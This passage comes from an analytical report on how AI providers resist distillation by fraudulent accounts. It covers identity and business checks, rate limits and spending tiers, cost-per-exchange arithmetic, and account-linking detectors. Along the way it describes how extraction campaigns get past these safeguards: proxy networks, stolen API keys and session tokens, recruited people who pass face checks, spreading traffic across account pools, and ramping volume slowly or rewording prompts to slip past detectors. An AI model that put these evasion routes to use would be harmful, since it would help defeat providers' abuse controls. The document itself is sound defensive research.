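A provider can get stronger evidence of identity by asking for a government document and a live photograph, then comparing the faces. This establishes that someone resembling the portrait had the document. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check run by an outside company, Persona. Customers need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and a phone with a camera, and they may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. Accepting those would let many accounts use the same image of a document.

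Anthropic asks only some users for identification. Qian dates the first checks to April 2026, and PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported in June that the company was preparing to ask some users for documents. The help page mentions access to certain capabilities and routine integrity checks as possible triggers. Anthropic can also require identification when it suspects abuse.

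OpenAI began earlier. In April 2025 it introduced a verification process for organisations that wanted to use its advanced models through the API, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported. Someone had to present a government ID from a country where OpenAI offered the API. Under the current rules, in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, certain products and models may require an identity check, a business check or both. Separately, the company sometimes asks users for ID to confirm that they are eligible to use its services at all, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

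OpenAI allows each person to verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify several can lead to a block. This limit matters more for preventing bulk extraction than which documents OpenAI accepts, because without it one cooperative person with a valid passport could verify hundreds of accounts. Anthropic's help page lists no similar limit, though Anthropic may enforce one without announcing it.

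The extractor then needs many faces to pass the check. Qian reports that some suppliers use forged documents and deepfakes, while others send agents to lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people who will complete the check in person. Her account of the recruiting rests on informal conversations and desk research, so it doesn't show how much of the supply comes from recruiting. She cites as a precedent the black market around Worldcoin, a project that registers people by scanning their irises, where sellers offered scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. This is the closest available figure for the price of passing a live check, but nobody seems to have measured the price for a Claude or OpenAI account.

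### Registered businesses and their owners

A business check links the account to a company in official records. Anthropic asks for the company's legal name, address and registration number, plus photo ID from the person applying. OpenAI may also ask for a tax number, official documents, proof that the applicant is authorized to act for the company, and a description of how the company plans to use the models. Its reviewers may compare the answers with registration or tax records. Registering a company generally takes more time and money than buying a phone number, and it creates records that can be traced.

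A registration number doesn't reveal who ultimately controls a company, which matters because Anthropic restricts customers by ownership as well as location. Anthropic explained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese firms had kept using its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Since September 2025, it has refused any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a region where it doesn't sell, including those more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. A Singapore company whose Dubai parent belongs to a Shenzhen group would be ineligible even if all its staff worked in Singapore.

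Enforcing the ownership rule requires tracing the whole chain of owners. Public company registers in many countries don't show this chain, and applicants can hide their ownership by putting shares in another person's name. A shell company like MiniMax's could pass a check of its name, address and registration number while breaking the rule. The rule still gives Anthropic grounds to close the account once it discovers who owns the company.

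Certain customers get closer scrutiny because their accounts are worth more. In February, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most often. Universities often get discounts, and startups get free credits, which Kirk reports are worth up to $100,000 from Anthropic and up to $350,000 from Google. Security researchers want help with work that the ordinary models refuse. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) reports that Anthropic expanded its programme for them into three tiers on 6 October. Anthropic verifies every applicant, retains data to watch for misuse, and reviews the top tier with the US government.

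### What an identity costs per exchange

Suppose an account costs c to create and yields n exchanges before the provider bans it. Creating the account then adds c/n to the cost of each exchange. A check can increase this cost by raising c, or by helping the provider find and ban the account sooner, which lowers n.

In this example, an attacker wants to collect 800,000 exchanges, the size of DeepSeek's published fine-tuning set. All other figures are invented. Each account collects 400 exchanges a day. Opening an account costs $2 with an email address, phone number and virtual card, and a face check adds $30.

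| Defence | Cost per account, c | Days before ban | Exchanges per account, n | Identity cost per exchange, c/n | Accounts needed | Total identity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light checks, slow bans | $2 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.05 cents | 200 | $400 |
| Face check, slow bans | $32 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.8 cents | 200 | $6,400 |
| Light checks, fast bans | $2 | 0.5 | 200 | 1 cent | 4,000 | $8,000 |
| Face check, fast bans | $32 | 0.5 | 200 | 16 cents | 4,000 | $128,000 |

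A company that trains large models would hardly notice $6,400 or $8,000, but the two measures together raise the cost by a factor of 320. The face check makes an account 16 times as expensive, and the faster ban makes it yield a twentieth as much. The last row also requires 4,000 different people if the provider enforces a limit of one account per person, and recruiting that many may be harder than covering their pay.

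The disclosed campaigns differ widely in how many exchanges each account sent. Zhipu ran 273 accounts in one ten-day period, and Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges through Zhipu's reasoning-extraction process in ten days of June. If the two periods were the same, each account sent about 2,800 exchanges. Xiaomi's accounts averaged around 270, and the accounts that forwarded requests from Moonshot's customers averaged 56 in ten days. At the American price of $0.26, a phone check would have cost Zhipu about a hundredth of a cent per exchange and Moonshot about half a cent. A $30 face check would have cost Zhipu about 1 cent per exchange, Xiaomi 11 cents and Moonshot 54 cents. These per-exchange costs are probably overestimates, since the accounts may also have sent other traffic.

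At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, an exchange of 10,000 tokens costs 10 cents. Phone checks add very little to that. A face check could add several times the price of the exchange, but only if the extractor makes few exchanges per account. An expensive identity check therefore pushes extractors to send more through each account, which makes them easier to detect with other defences.

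The calculation changes when an account costs money or comes with free usage. Qian reports that resellers split Anthropic's $200 monthly plan among several customers. For them, a $30 face check raises the first month's cost by only 15%. Qian also reports that resellers register accounts in bulk to collect a $5 credit from Anthropic. If registration costs 50 cents, they gain $4.50 per account, so c is effectively negative. Kirk found a similar scheme on Amazon's cloud, where a reseller hoarded $100 bonus credits and had nearly 900 active users. Withholding credits until a customer passes a strong check would remove that gain without inconveniencing customers who pay for their usage.

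Market prices suggest that current checks have not made access expensive. Qian found resellers in China typically charging 70–90% less than the official price for Claude. Such discounts would be hard to sustain if identities were a large expense. But resale prices are an imprecise measure of that expense, because some resellers also make money by saving and selling customers' conversations, and some secretly substitute a cheaper model. Qian cites an audit of 17 proxies by researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center, in which access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% through Google's own API. An extractor who buys from such a seller may be collecting answers from the wrong model.

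### Access through someone else's account

Identity checks verify the person who opens an account, so they do little to stop someone else from using it. Thieves can steal an API key or a session token, the data that keeps a user logged in. A valid session token lets them skip the login page, including any second factor such as a texted code. Kirk's team examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and released on a Telegram channel in August. The data contained thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies and dozens of working API keys.

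A stolen key is more useful than a new fraudulent account because the account's real owner has passed every check and usually has a normal history. The owner also pays for the thief's usage. Kirk mentions a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for usage he hadn't authorised, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone contained the fraud. He recommends capping spending on each key and restricting it to a list of IP addresses. Such a list would stop most thieves outside the customer's network, but the customer has to set it up.

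Kirk also recommends passkeys, which tie a login to a cryptographic key on the user's device, and says his team has not yet seen them used in sign-up fraud. He works for Okta, which sells login software. Fraudsters may also not have needed passkeys so far. A passkey can't prevent the theft of a session token issued after login.

Some account owners willingly hand over access. Qian lists the resale of other people's unused quota as one of the proxy networks' sources of supply. In that case the identity document, the live face and the payment are all genuine, and only the later use breaks the rules. A provider could repeat the face check every month, but the owner can be paid to pass it again.

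Cloud platforms and resellers stand between the provider and the user. A developer who uses Claude through a cloud platform opens an account with the platform, which may apply different checks from Anthropic's, so Anthropic's ownership rule depends partly on how carefully the platform checks its customers. A proxy network removes even that safeguard. Qian writes that when the provider bans one of the network's accounts, suppliers can set up a new proxy within hours.

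### The cost to honest customers

Customers who go through a strong check hand over a copy of their passport and an image of their face. Anthropic says that Persona holds these images on its own systems, that Anthropic opens the records only when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, and that neither company may use them for advertising or to train Anthropic's models. This limits what Anthropic can leak, but a breach at Persona could still expose the images, and a person can't replace their face as they would a password.

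The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* objects more broadly, mainly to laws that would require AI companies to identify and monitor customers. The think tank warns that records of security researchers' questions would show a thief where companies are vulnerable, and that researchers who knew about the records would ask less. It adds that compliance burdens startups more than large companies. It mainly compares these laws to American banking rules, which in one year cost $59 billion to follow and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the tax authority. That comparison may be somewhat unfair, since other agencies can use the reports and criminals may avoid banks because of them. It also applies less directly to a check that a company adopts voluntarily and can narrow or drop.

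Strong checks can also exclude legitimate customers. OpenAI accepts documents only from supported countries. In the forum thread *Organization Verification Policy*, a customer asked whether a Russian passport would disqualify its holder regardless of where they lived, and someone complained in reply that Persona explains little about which countries it supports. Another customer, ryanlldridge, submitted a screen capture of an ID instead of a photo of the physical document. OpenAI rejected it, and the site then blocked a second attempt. In *Organization could not be verified*, a customer who had paid $200 for the service had tried a passport, a driving licence and a national ID card without success.

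Forum complaints can't show how often this happens, because people whose checks succeed have little reason to post. But OpenAI's rules make mistakes hard to correct. According to its help page, staff cannot manually override a result or give details about a decision, and retries and appeals are available only in some cases. Anthropic's written policy is more forgiving. It allows several attempts and then directs the customer to a form for human help. Even customers who pass OpenAI's check may have to wait, because approval takes time to reach all its products, and approval for one doesn't necessarily activate another.

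People recruited to pass identity checks for others can also be harmed. Qian points out that whoever holds their faces and documents can reuse them to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving the recruits in legal trouble. Stricter checks could increase demand for such recruits.

Regional limits drive ordinary users in China to the same proxy networks that extractors use. Qian argues that blocking access rarely stops determined users and mostly creates a market for ways around the block. Selling directly to ordinary users would shrink that market, but Anthropic restricts the region for legal and security reasons beyond distillation.

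Defenders of identity checks reply that a provider often has no better way to tell honest and dishonest customers apart. Anthropic makes this argument about biological research, where a request can look the same whether the user wants a medicine or a toxin. It concludes that providers need evidence about the account and the institution behind it. Cato makes nearly the same observation, using the example of a hospital's security tester and a ransomware gang who type the same prompt, but concludes that checks will mostly reveal who fills in the form honestly. They disagree about how well a provider can verify what customers claim. The measured prices for phone numbers support Cato's view. Nobody has published evidence either way on face checks that strictly limit each person to one account.

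Providers can reduce the harm by limiting which customers they check. Cato itself accepts identity checks where a company gives a small group early access to its most capable systems. OpenAI lets customers who fail verification keep their existing access, so a rejected student goes without some models or features but keeps the account. Extractors keep their existing access too, but they usually want the newest and most capable models most, and a provider can require a strong check for those without asking everyone else for a passport.

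## Rate limits and usage patterns of single accounts

Providers can limit how much each account uses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do this, partly to keep one customer from overloading the servers and partly to prevent abuse. They can also check an account's usage volume for signs that it doesn't belong to an ordinary customer.

### The token bucket

According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company enforces its limits with the token bucket algorithm. A token here is a permit to send a request, not a unit of text. Each account has a bucket that starts full and holds at most b permits. Each request uses one permit, and new permits arrive at a steady rate r until the bucket is full. If the bucket is empty when a request arrives, the server refuses it with an error, and the customer's program has to wait and retry.

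An account that starts with b permits and gains r permits per second can send at most b + rt requests in t seconds. With b = 10 and r = 1, a script could send ten requests at once and then one per second, which makes 70 in the first minute and 86,410 in the first day. The amount an extractor can collect in a day therefore depends almost entirely on r, while the bucket size b mainly affects bursts, which can overload servers.

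Each account has its own bucket, so N accounts can send N(b + rt) requests. If the provider halves b and r, an extractor can restore the original total by doubling N. Creating more API keys within one account doesn't raise the limit, because Anthropic counts all of an organisation's requests together. Google counts requests per project, and a customer can have several projects. But *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* explains that Google's monthly spending cap covers the whole billing account.

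Providers apply several limits at once. In November 2026, Anthropic's lowest standard tier allowed a customer 1,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute on the Opus 4 models. By the request limit alone, three such accounts could have sent everything Alibaba sent on its peak day. The output limit is much tighter when answers are long. At 10,000 tokens per answer, it allows 40 answers a minute, or 57,600 a day, which is still nearly as many as the s1 team collected in total.

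Anthropic's input limit doesn't count cached text (text stored from an earlier request), so customers can send more than the stated limit. A coding agent, a program that has a model write and test software over many steps, mostly resends earlier conversation. If 80% of its input comes from the cache, the customer can send five times the limit. This exemption is sensible for honest programmers, but it also makes it easier to run the long coding sessions that several extractors wanted.

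### Usage tiers and spending caps

The monthly spending cap stops an extractor much sooner than the per-minute limits do. At the earlier assumption of 10 cents per exchange, an account with a $500 cap gets 5,000 exchanges. At 40 exchanges a minute, it reaches the cap in about two hours. Anthropic then refuses further requests until the next month unless it agrees to raise the cap.

The cap depends on the account's usage tier. The table combines Anthropic's tiers with those in OpenAI's *Rate limits* and in Google's documentation for the Gemini API. The last two columns are calculated using the assumed price of 10 cents.

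| Tier | How an account qualifies | Monthly cap | Exchanges per month | Accounts needed for 800,000 exchanges in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Start | automatic assignment | $500 | 5,000 | 160 |
| Anthropic Build | automatic assignment | $1,000 | 10,000 | 80 |
| Anthropic Scale | automatic assignment | $200,000 | 2 million | 1 |
| OpenAI Build | $5 of credit bought | $500 | 5,000 | 160 |
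| OpenAI Launch | $100 of credit bought | $5,000 | 50,000 | 16 |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 of credit bought | $200,000 | 2 million | 1 |
| Google Tier 1 | active billing account | $250 | 2,500 | 320 |
| Google Tier 2 | $100 paid, 3 days since first payment | $2,000 | 20,000 | 40 |
| Google Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, 30 days since first payment | $20,000 to over $100,000 | 200,000 to over 1 million | 4 or fewer |

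A single account in the top tier can collect a full fine-tuning set. At OpenAI, an extractor can reach that tier just by buying $500 of credit, which it can then spend on requests. The forum thread *How to move up in Usage Tiers* quotes older, stricter rules that required $1,000 and at least 30 days since the first payment. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Rate limits*, from September 2026, still required $1,000 but had no waiting period.

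A waiting period is useful mainly against stolen cards. Thirty days gives most cardholders time to see the charge on a statement and dispute it before the account can spend large sums. The wait does little against an extractor who pays legitimately and opens accounts a month in advance, or one who steals an API key from a company already in the top tier.

Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* explains that an account's limits rise automatically based on its usage history and standing, and that no deposit or purchase will raise them. Customers can also request higher limits once they use at least half of their current ones. New organisations may start in an Evaluation tier below the standard limits, which Anthropic describes as a measure against fraud and abuse. An extractor who wants a high limit therefore has to use the account for a while first, which gives Anthropic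 more activity to examine. The same rule also delays new companies that have a sudden, legitimate need for higher limits.

These limits don't necessarily apply when customers access the same model through another service. Google Cloud's *Standard PayGo* sets a customer's tier by the organisation's spending over the past 30 days. The tiers have no limits on requests per minute, but there is a system limit of 30,000 per minute for each model and region.

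### Signs of extraction in an account's volume

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to monitor how much customers use relative to their subscriptions, whether new accounts immediately use the maximum, and whether an account's throughput is on the scale of a large company's. These patterns can point to extraction, but honest customers also show them.

A provider can compare an account's usage with its subscription fee by calculating what the same requests would have cost through the API. Suppose a customer on a $200 monthly plan sends 500 requests a day. At 10 cents each, these would cost $1,500 over 30 days, or 7.5 times the fee. A ratio this high could come from a team sharing one login or from a programmer running several coding agents at once. The ratio can also stay low for each account when a group spreads its requests across enough of them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's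 Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that StepFun, one of the companies the agencies accuse, used pools of employee accounts and balanced the load between them.

New accounts usually start slowly, because people try a product before relying on it. An extractor who expects a ban has good reason to use an account heavily from the first day. The reseller account from Anthropic's biology investigation fits this pattern, since it was handling thousands of messages a day soon after it opened. But a company that moves a finished product from another provider also starts at full volume, as does a researcher who opens an account to run standard tests of a new model's abilities on the day it comes out.

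An extractor can avoid this signal by increasing traffic gradually, but the extraction then starts more slowly. Johnson reports that activity across the campaign OpenAI disrupted was low from 1 July and gradually increased until the spike on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI hasn't said whether individual accounts also started slowly.

Throughput on the scale of a large company is suspicious when the account belongs to an individual or a little-known business, but providers also sell high throughput. Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 requests in a single batch, which the customer submits all at once and gets results for later. OpenAI recommends batches to customers who don't need immediate answers. A small firm that uses a model to sort an archive of old documents could send as many requests as a large company for one weekend and then very few.

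A popular app creates a different problem, because the provider may see thousands of users as one busy account. OpenAI advises developers to set a usage limit for each user and to consider reviewing those who exceed it. This helps if the developer is honest, but a proxy network has no reason to enforce such limits.

Round-the-clock activity could be a further signal, since people sleep and scripts don't. One way to measure it is the entropy of the account's activity over the day,

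H = −Σ pₕ log₂ pₕ,

where pₕ is the share of requests in hour h. Requests spread evenly over all 24 hours give the maximum, about 4.6 bits, while requests spread evenly over a ten-hour working day give 3.3. Coding agents left running overnight, batch jobs and customer-service software with users in many time zones all score high too.

Stopping for 14 hours a day would cut more than half the daily volume of an account already at its rate limit, but an account far below the limit could send all the same requests in the other 10 hours. Forwarded requests may not need rescheduling, since they arrive when real customers are awake. Most of Moonshot's accounts also appeared to be in Singapore, which shares China's time zone, or Japan, which is one hour ahead, so a Chinese customer's working hours would have looked normal there.

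### Requests per account per day

The last column uses the disclosed figures to give a rough estimate of how busy each account was. It divides the number of requests by the number of accounts and the number of days. The providers did not report this estimate themselves.

| Activity | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July spike | 16,000 | over 4,000 users | 2 | about 2 |
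| Moonshot's forwarding | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |
| Xiaomi's campaign | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Alibaba, in Anthropic's June letter | over 28.8 million | nearly 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
| Zhipu's reasoning extraction | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Alibaba's peak day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |

If a provider reviewed every account that sent more than 500 requests in a day, the average account on Alibaba's peak day would be well over the threshold. Zhipu's accounts might be too. The table counts only Zhipu's reasoning extraction, but if the same 273 accounts sent all 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu in ten days, each sent an average of about 1,100 a day.

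The threshold is far too high to catch the average account in the other rows. To catch Moonshot's average account, the provider would have to review anyone who asks Claude six questions a day. OpenAI's figure is even lower, but it is the least informative because it excludes any requests from the same users that didn't match the extraction pattern.

Even a threshold of 500 requests a day would flag honest customers, since a programmer running several coding agents could pass it by the afternoon. Providers don't seem to have published how many requests their legitimate accounts send, so outsiders can't estimate the false positive rate. SecureWorld makes a similar point about the agencies' advice, which is that behavioural rules can mistake a large customer or a benchmarking project for a distillation campaign and can also miss real campaigns.

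The averages also don't show how unevenly traffic may have been spread across accounts. If a tenth of the accounts on Alibaba's peak day sent 90% of the traffic, each of those 350 sent about 7,700 requests and the others about 95 each. A threshold of 1,000 requests a day would then catch 90% of the traffic, but it would catch none if every account sent 860. With the same split, Moonshot's busiest accounts would each have sent only 50 requests a day, too few to stand out.

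Averaging over time also distorts the figures. Alibaba's average of 26 requests per account per day in the June letter is right only if all 25,000 accounts were active for all 45 days. Many probably weren't, since Anthropic was banning accounts and the operators were opening new ones. If each account lasted two days, it sent nearly 580 requests a day, and a threshold of 500 a day would have caught it. Anthropic's February totals come to around 670 exchanges per account, but they don't include dates, so those exchanges could have taken a day or several months.

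### What limits cost an extractor

Rate limits cap the number of exchanges an extractor can collect from an account before the provider bans it. If the limit allows a burst of b exchanges and a sustained rate of r, an account banned after time T yields at most b + rT exchanges. An identity that costs c therefore costs at least c/(b + rT) per exchange, and the provider can raise this minimum by lowering the limit or banning the account sooner.

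The published limits are too high to explain why the disclosed campaigns used so many accounts. At 1,000 requests a minute, one account could have sent all of Moonshot's 300,000 forwarded requests in five hours. Even under the $500 monthly cap, about 60 accounts would have been enough at 10 cents per request, but Moonshot's traffic came through 5,380. The proxy network may have spread the requests to avoid attention, or the accounts may also have been used for other customers.

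Free credit may also explain the number of requests per account. Each account sent about 56 of Moonshot's requests, which would cost $5.60 at the assumed price, close to the $5 sign-up credit that resellers reportedly collect. This could easily be a coincidence, since the real price per request isn't known. But if the network relied on free credit, withholding that credit would have disrupted it more than any limit on requests per minute.

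Much lower limits for unproven accounts would affect extractors more, and Anthropic's Evaluation tier is a step toward such limits. To collect 3 million exchanges a day from accounts limited to 100 each, an extractor would need 30,000 accounts at once, compared with about 3,500 on Alibaba's peak day. The largest proxy network that Anthropic has described had more than 20,000. At the $2 per account assumed earlier, 30,000 accounts would cost $60,000, which a large developer can afford. But each account also needs an email address, a payment method and an internet connection, and the more accounts an operator runs, the harder it is to avoid reusing these across accounts.

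## Linking accounts that belong to one campaign

Account linking means inferring from shared attributes or behaviour that several accounts have one operator. The 5,380 accounts that forwarded Moonshot's requests averaged six requests a day each, a volume that looks harmless unless the accounts' requests are counted together.

Computer scientists call posing as many users a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur argued that in networks of computers that rely on one another, one participant can practically always pose as many unless a trusted authority vouches for identities. The exceptions require unrealistic conditions, such as participants with similar computing power who all prove it at the same time. A model provider can act as the authority for its own customers, but only as well as its identity checks work, and a phone check costs pennies to pass. The provider therefore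 also has to look for accounts that are suspiciously similar.

### Weighing what two accounts share

The provider starts by recording attributes of each account, such as its payment card, IP address, email domain, sign-up time, the software that sends its requests and the wording of its prompts. Some matches are much stronger evidence of a link than others. Two accounts that share a payment card are more likely to be connected than two that both use Gmail, which has millions of unrelated users.

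Let m be the probability that two accounts with the same operator share an attribute, and f the probability that two unrelated accounts do. One way to weigh a match is to multiply the odds of a common operator by m/f. Matches on rare values count for more because their f is small. Adding the logarithms, log₂(m/f), is often more convenient than multiplying the ratios. The percentages in this table are invented.

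| Match | Same operator, m | Unrelated accounts, f | Ratio, m/f | Weight in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same large email service | 50% | 25% | 2 | 1.0 |
| Same issuer of virtual cards | 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 6.6 |
| Sign-up within the same hour | 5% | 0.01% | 500 | 9.0 |
| Same payment card | 1% | 0.0001% | 10,000 | 13.3 |

Suppose a provider has a million accounts and has caught one fraudulent account whose operator holds 1,000 of them. The odds that another account picked at random has the same operator are about 1 to 1,000. If the two accounts signed up within the same hour, the odds rise to 1 to 2. If they also used the same issuer of virtual cards, the odds rise to 50 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

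This multiplication is valid only if unrelated accounts match on the two attributes independently. If a lecturer tells 200 students to open accounts during a class and the university gives them virtual cards to pay with, every pair of students matches on both attributes. Multiplying would then count one innocent cause as two pieces of evidence.

### Finding dense groups

Next the provider builds a graph in which each account is a point and a line joins any two accounts whose combined weight passes a threshold. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, which is too many to compare. The provider can list the accounts that share each card or address and compare only accounts on the same list. It can skip very long lists, since an attribute shared by 100,000 accounts is weak evidence that any two of them belong to the same campaign.

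Putting all accounts connected by a chain of links into the same group fails when too many of the links are due to chance. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed that in a random graph, once the average point has more than one link, a large share of the points suddenly merges into a single group. With a million accounts, the average account gets one chance link when one in a million unrelated pairs is wrongly linked. At ten times that error rate, nearly all the provider's customers would end up in one supposed campaign.

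Looking for dense groups avoids much of this problem. Fifty accounts form 1,225 pairs. If one operator runs all 50, perhaps 980 of those pairs are linked, compared with only 49 in a chain where each account happens to share something with the next. A clustering program can cut the chain and keep the dense group.

Keeping banned accounts in the graph is useful because operators reuse equipment. In the biology investigation, Anthropic traced the reseller's logins to proxies that a banned account farm had also used, a link that a graph of only active accounts would not have shown.

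### Matching prompts that are almost identical

An operator can buy new cards and addresses, but the program that collects the data often reuses the same prompt template. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request is not suspicious, but Anthropic saw variations of such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) makes the general point that evidence too weak to use in one request can build up over many.

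Variations defeat an exact comparison, so the provider needs a measure of near-duplication. It can cut each prompt into overlapping sequences of three words. If A and B are the sets of sequences in two prompts, their similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either one.

MinHash, which Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s to find copies of web pages, estimates J without storing the prompts. A hash function turns every sequence into a random-looking number, and the provider keeps only the smallest number for each prompt. Every sequence in the two prompts is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall, and the two minimums agree only if the sequence that produces it is in both prompts. The probability that they agree is therefore J. If the provider repeats this with 100 hash functions, the share of minimums that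 agree estimates J with a standard error of at most 0.05.

Comparing every pair of prompts would still take too long, so the provider can split each prompt's 100 numbers into 20 blocks of five and compare two prompts only if they match on at least one whole block. Two prompts with similarity J match this way with probability 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰, which is over 99.9% when J is 0.8 and about 5% when J is 0.3.

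Jaccard similarity (J) can miss a shared template when prompts are long. If two prompts share a 40-word instruction and each adds 40 words of its own, J is about 0.32. If each adds 400 words, J falls below 0.05. Comparing the opening instructions separately works better. Alibaba's software, for example, inserted a fixed prompt into every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. That prompt would have been easy to match, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it linked the accounts this way.

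An extractor can also have a model reword the instruction each time, which changes the three-word sequences but keeps the meaning. The provider then has to compare topics or meaning, which produces many more false matches.

### When a coincidence is too large

Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary accounts uses a certain template. The provider finds 50 accounts with the same payment pattern and sees that 20 of them use it. If template and payment were unrelated, the expected number would be 0.05. The probability of 20 or more is

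Σₖ₌₂₀⁵⁰ C(50, k) · 0.001ᵏ · 0.999⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴⁷.

Chance can't explain this, even if the provider checked billions of groups before finding it, but a popular tool can. Suppose the template comes with a coding program whose website recommends a particular virtual card. If 30% of the customers with that card use the program, a group of 50 will include 15 users of the program on average, and 20 or more about 8% of the time. To tell a campaign from a popular tool, the provider should check how common the template is among other customers with the same payment pattern.

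*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies how to link accounts when extractors have removed every link except the prompts. Khilar, an independent researcher, inserted simulated campaigns into WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Each campaign had 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 prompts a week, and no account sent more than a typical user. The most robust detector tested summarises the topics each account asks about, compares them with the previous four weeks of traffic, and looks for accounts whose topics differ from that traffic in the same direction.

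In 17 weeks of data that Khilar had not used to design it, this detector caught every campaign that took its prompts from a mathematics dataset, with false alarms in at most about 2% of weeks. In the earlier development weeks, methods that judged each account alone caught almost none. When half of each account's prompts were ordinary ones, the detector still caught the campaign in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the setup. It also raised an alarm every week when ten accounts ran a standard set of school mathematics questions, which a company might do to compare models.

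Khilar concludes that ordinary users limit detection because some of them also act alike. A detector can catch a campaign only if the campaign looks more unusual than the most unusual group of ordinary users that week. If an innocent group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, any detector that raises false alarms in at most a share α of weeks can catch the campaign in at most a share α/π of weeks. With α at 1% and π at 20%, that is at most one week in twenty.

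The result is hard to apply to a real provider. Campaign accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test, while a campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 would make up 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. An extractor could also raise its volume slowly, so that the detector learned to treat the campaign as normal. This cut the best detector's success from 98% to 32%.

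### Acting together and taking turns

Accounts can also be linked by the timing of their actions. The best-known precedent is SynchroTrap, which Qiang Cao and colleagues presented in 2014 and ran at Facebook and Instagram. It looks for accounts that repeatedly do the same thing at about the same time. Two actions match if they fall within a set time window and share either a target, such as a page to "like", or an IP address. The program calculates what share of two accounts' actions match, links the pairs above a threshold and groups the linked accounts. In one month it found over two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns, with a reported precision above 99%.

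Anthropic describes DeepSeek's accounts in similar terms, citing synchronised traffic, identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. But it gives no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how strong the synchronisation was or how many ordinary customers would have shown it.

Extractors' accounts probably follow a different pattern from fake Facebook accounts, which often have to act on the same page because a customer is paying for "likes" there. An extractor usually gains little from sending the same question through every account, so its software divides a list of questions among the accounts, and they end up taking turns.

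Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, tries to detect this from only two times per request, when it arrived and when the answer finished. Imagine eight copies of a script sharing 40 accounts. Each copy sends a request, waits for the answer, and sends the next one through another account. At most eight accounts are ever busy, and the total barely changes, because whenever one account falls idle another soon becomes active. With Xᵢ for the number of requests in progress on account i and N for the total, the test compares

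R = Var(N) / Σ Var(Xᵢ).

R is about 1 for independent customers. If the eight copies are busy 80% of the time and choose accounts at random, R is about 0.2.

If the software goes through its accounts in a fixed order, accounts next to each other in that order tend to be busy at overlapping times. Khilar could recover the order from these overlaps. Such software also gives every account nearly the same number of requests. In an hour of real traffic from Chutes, a public platform that runs language models, the detector found 46 accounts that each completed between 183 and 191 requests. Random assignment would typically have produced counts from about 160 to 215. Khilar doesn't claim that these accounts did anything wrong, and sharing accounts this way may be allowed on Chutes.

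When a provider refuses a request because an account has reached its rate limit, some software immediately tries the next account in its pool, which is a further clue that the accounts are linked. In Khilar's test, another account in the pool started a request within 0.3 seconds of a refusal far more often than its usual activity would explain.

But legitimate companies use the same software. Khilar included one that spread its work over ten keys, and the detector classified it as a campaign. If such companies outnumber campaigns by ten to one, about ten in every eleven alarms will be false. A provider can reduce these false alarms by treating all keys under one billing organisation as a single customer.

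### Finding the rest from a few known accounts

Linking works better when the provider already has good evidence against some accounts. In the campaign that OpenAI disrupted in July, the company first saw an extraction pattern in requests from more than 4,000 users. It then searched for related prompt patterns and expanded that group to a cluster of more than 15,000, according to The Tribune.

Khilar measured how well such an expansion can work. In the prompt study, a detector that started with 30% of a campaign's accounts recovered 96% to 100% of the full set. The conditions were favourable because the detector was given the campaign's size and used thresholds tuned on the test data. In the timing study, Khilar started with 20% of the accounts and ranked the rest by how well their activity fitted around that of the known ones. After 20 minutes of data, a randomly chosen campaign account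 ranked above a randomly chosen unrelated one 92% to 100% of the time for four common ways of choosing accounts. The range was 94% to 100% when Khilar mixed simulated campaigns with up to 3,069 real Chutes accounts.

Those percentages make the ranking look more precise than it is. In an earlier test with 703 accounts, one campaign scored 97% on this measure. But if the provider had taken as many accounts from the top of the list as the campaign had, 28% of them would have been innocent. With a million accounts to rank, many more innocent ones would reach the top. In the 703-account test, a campaign that kept one account for each long task could not be expanded at all.

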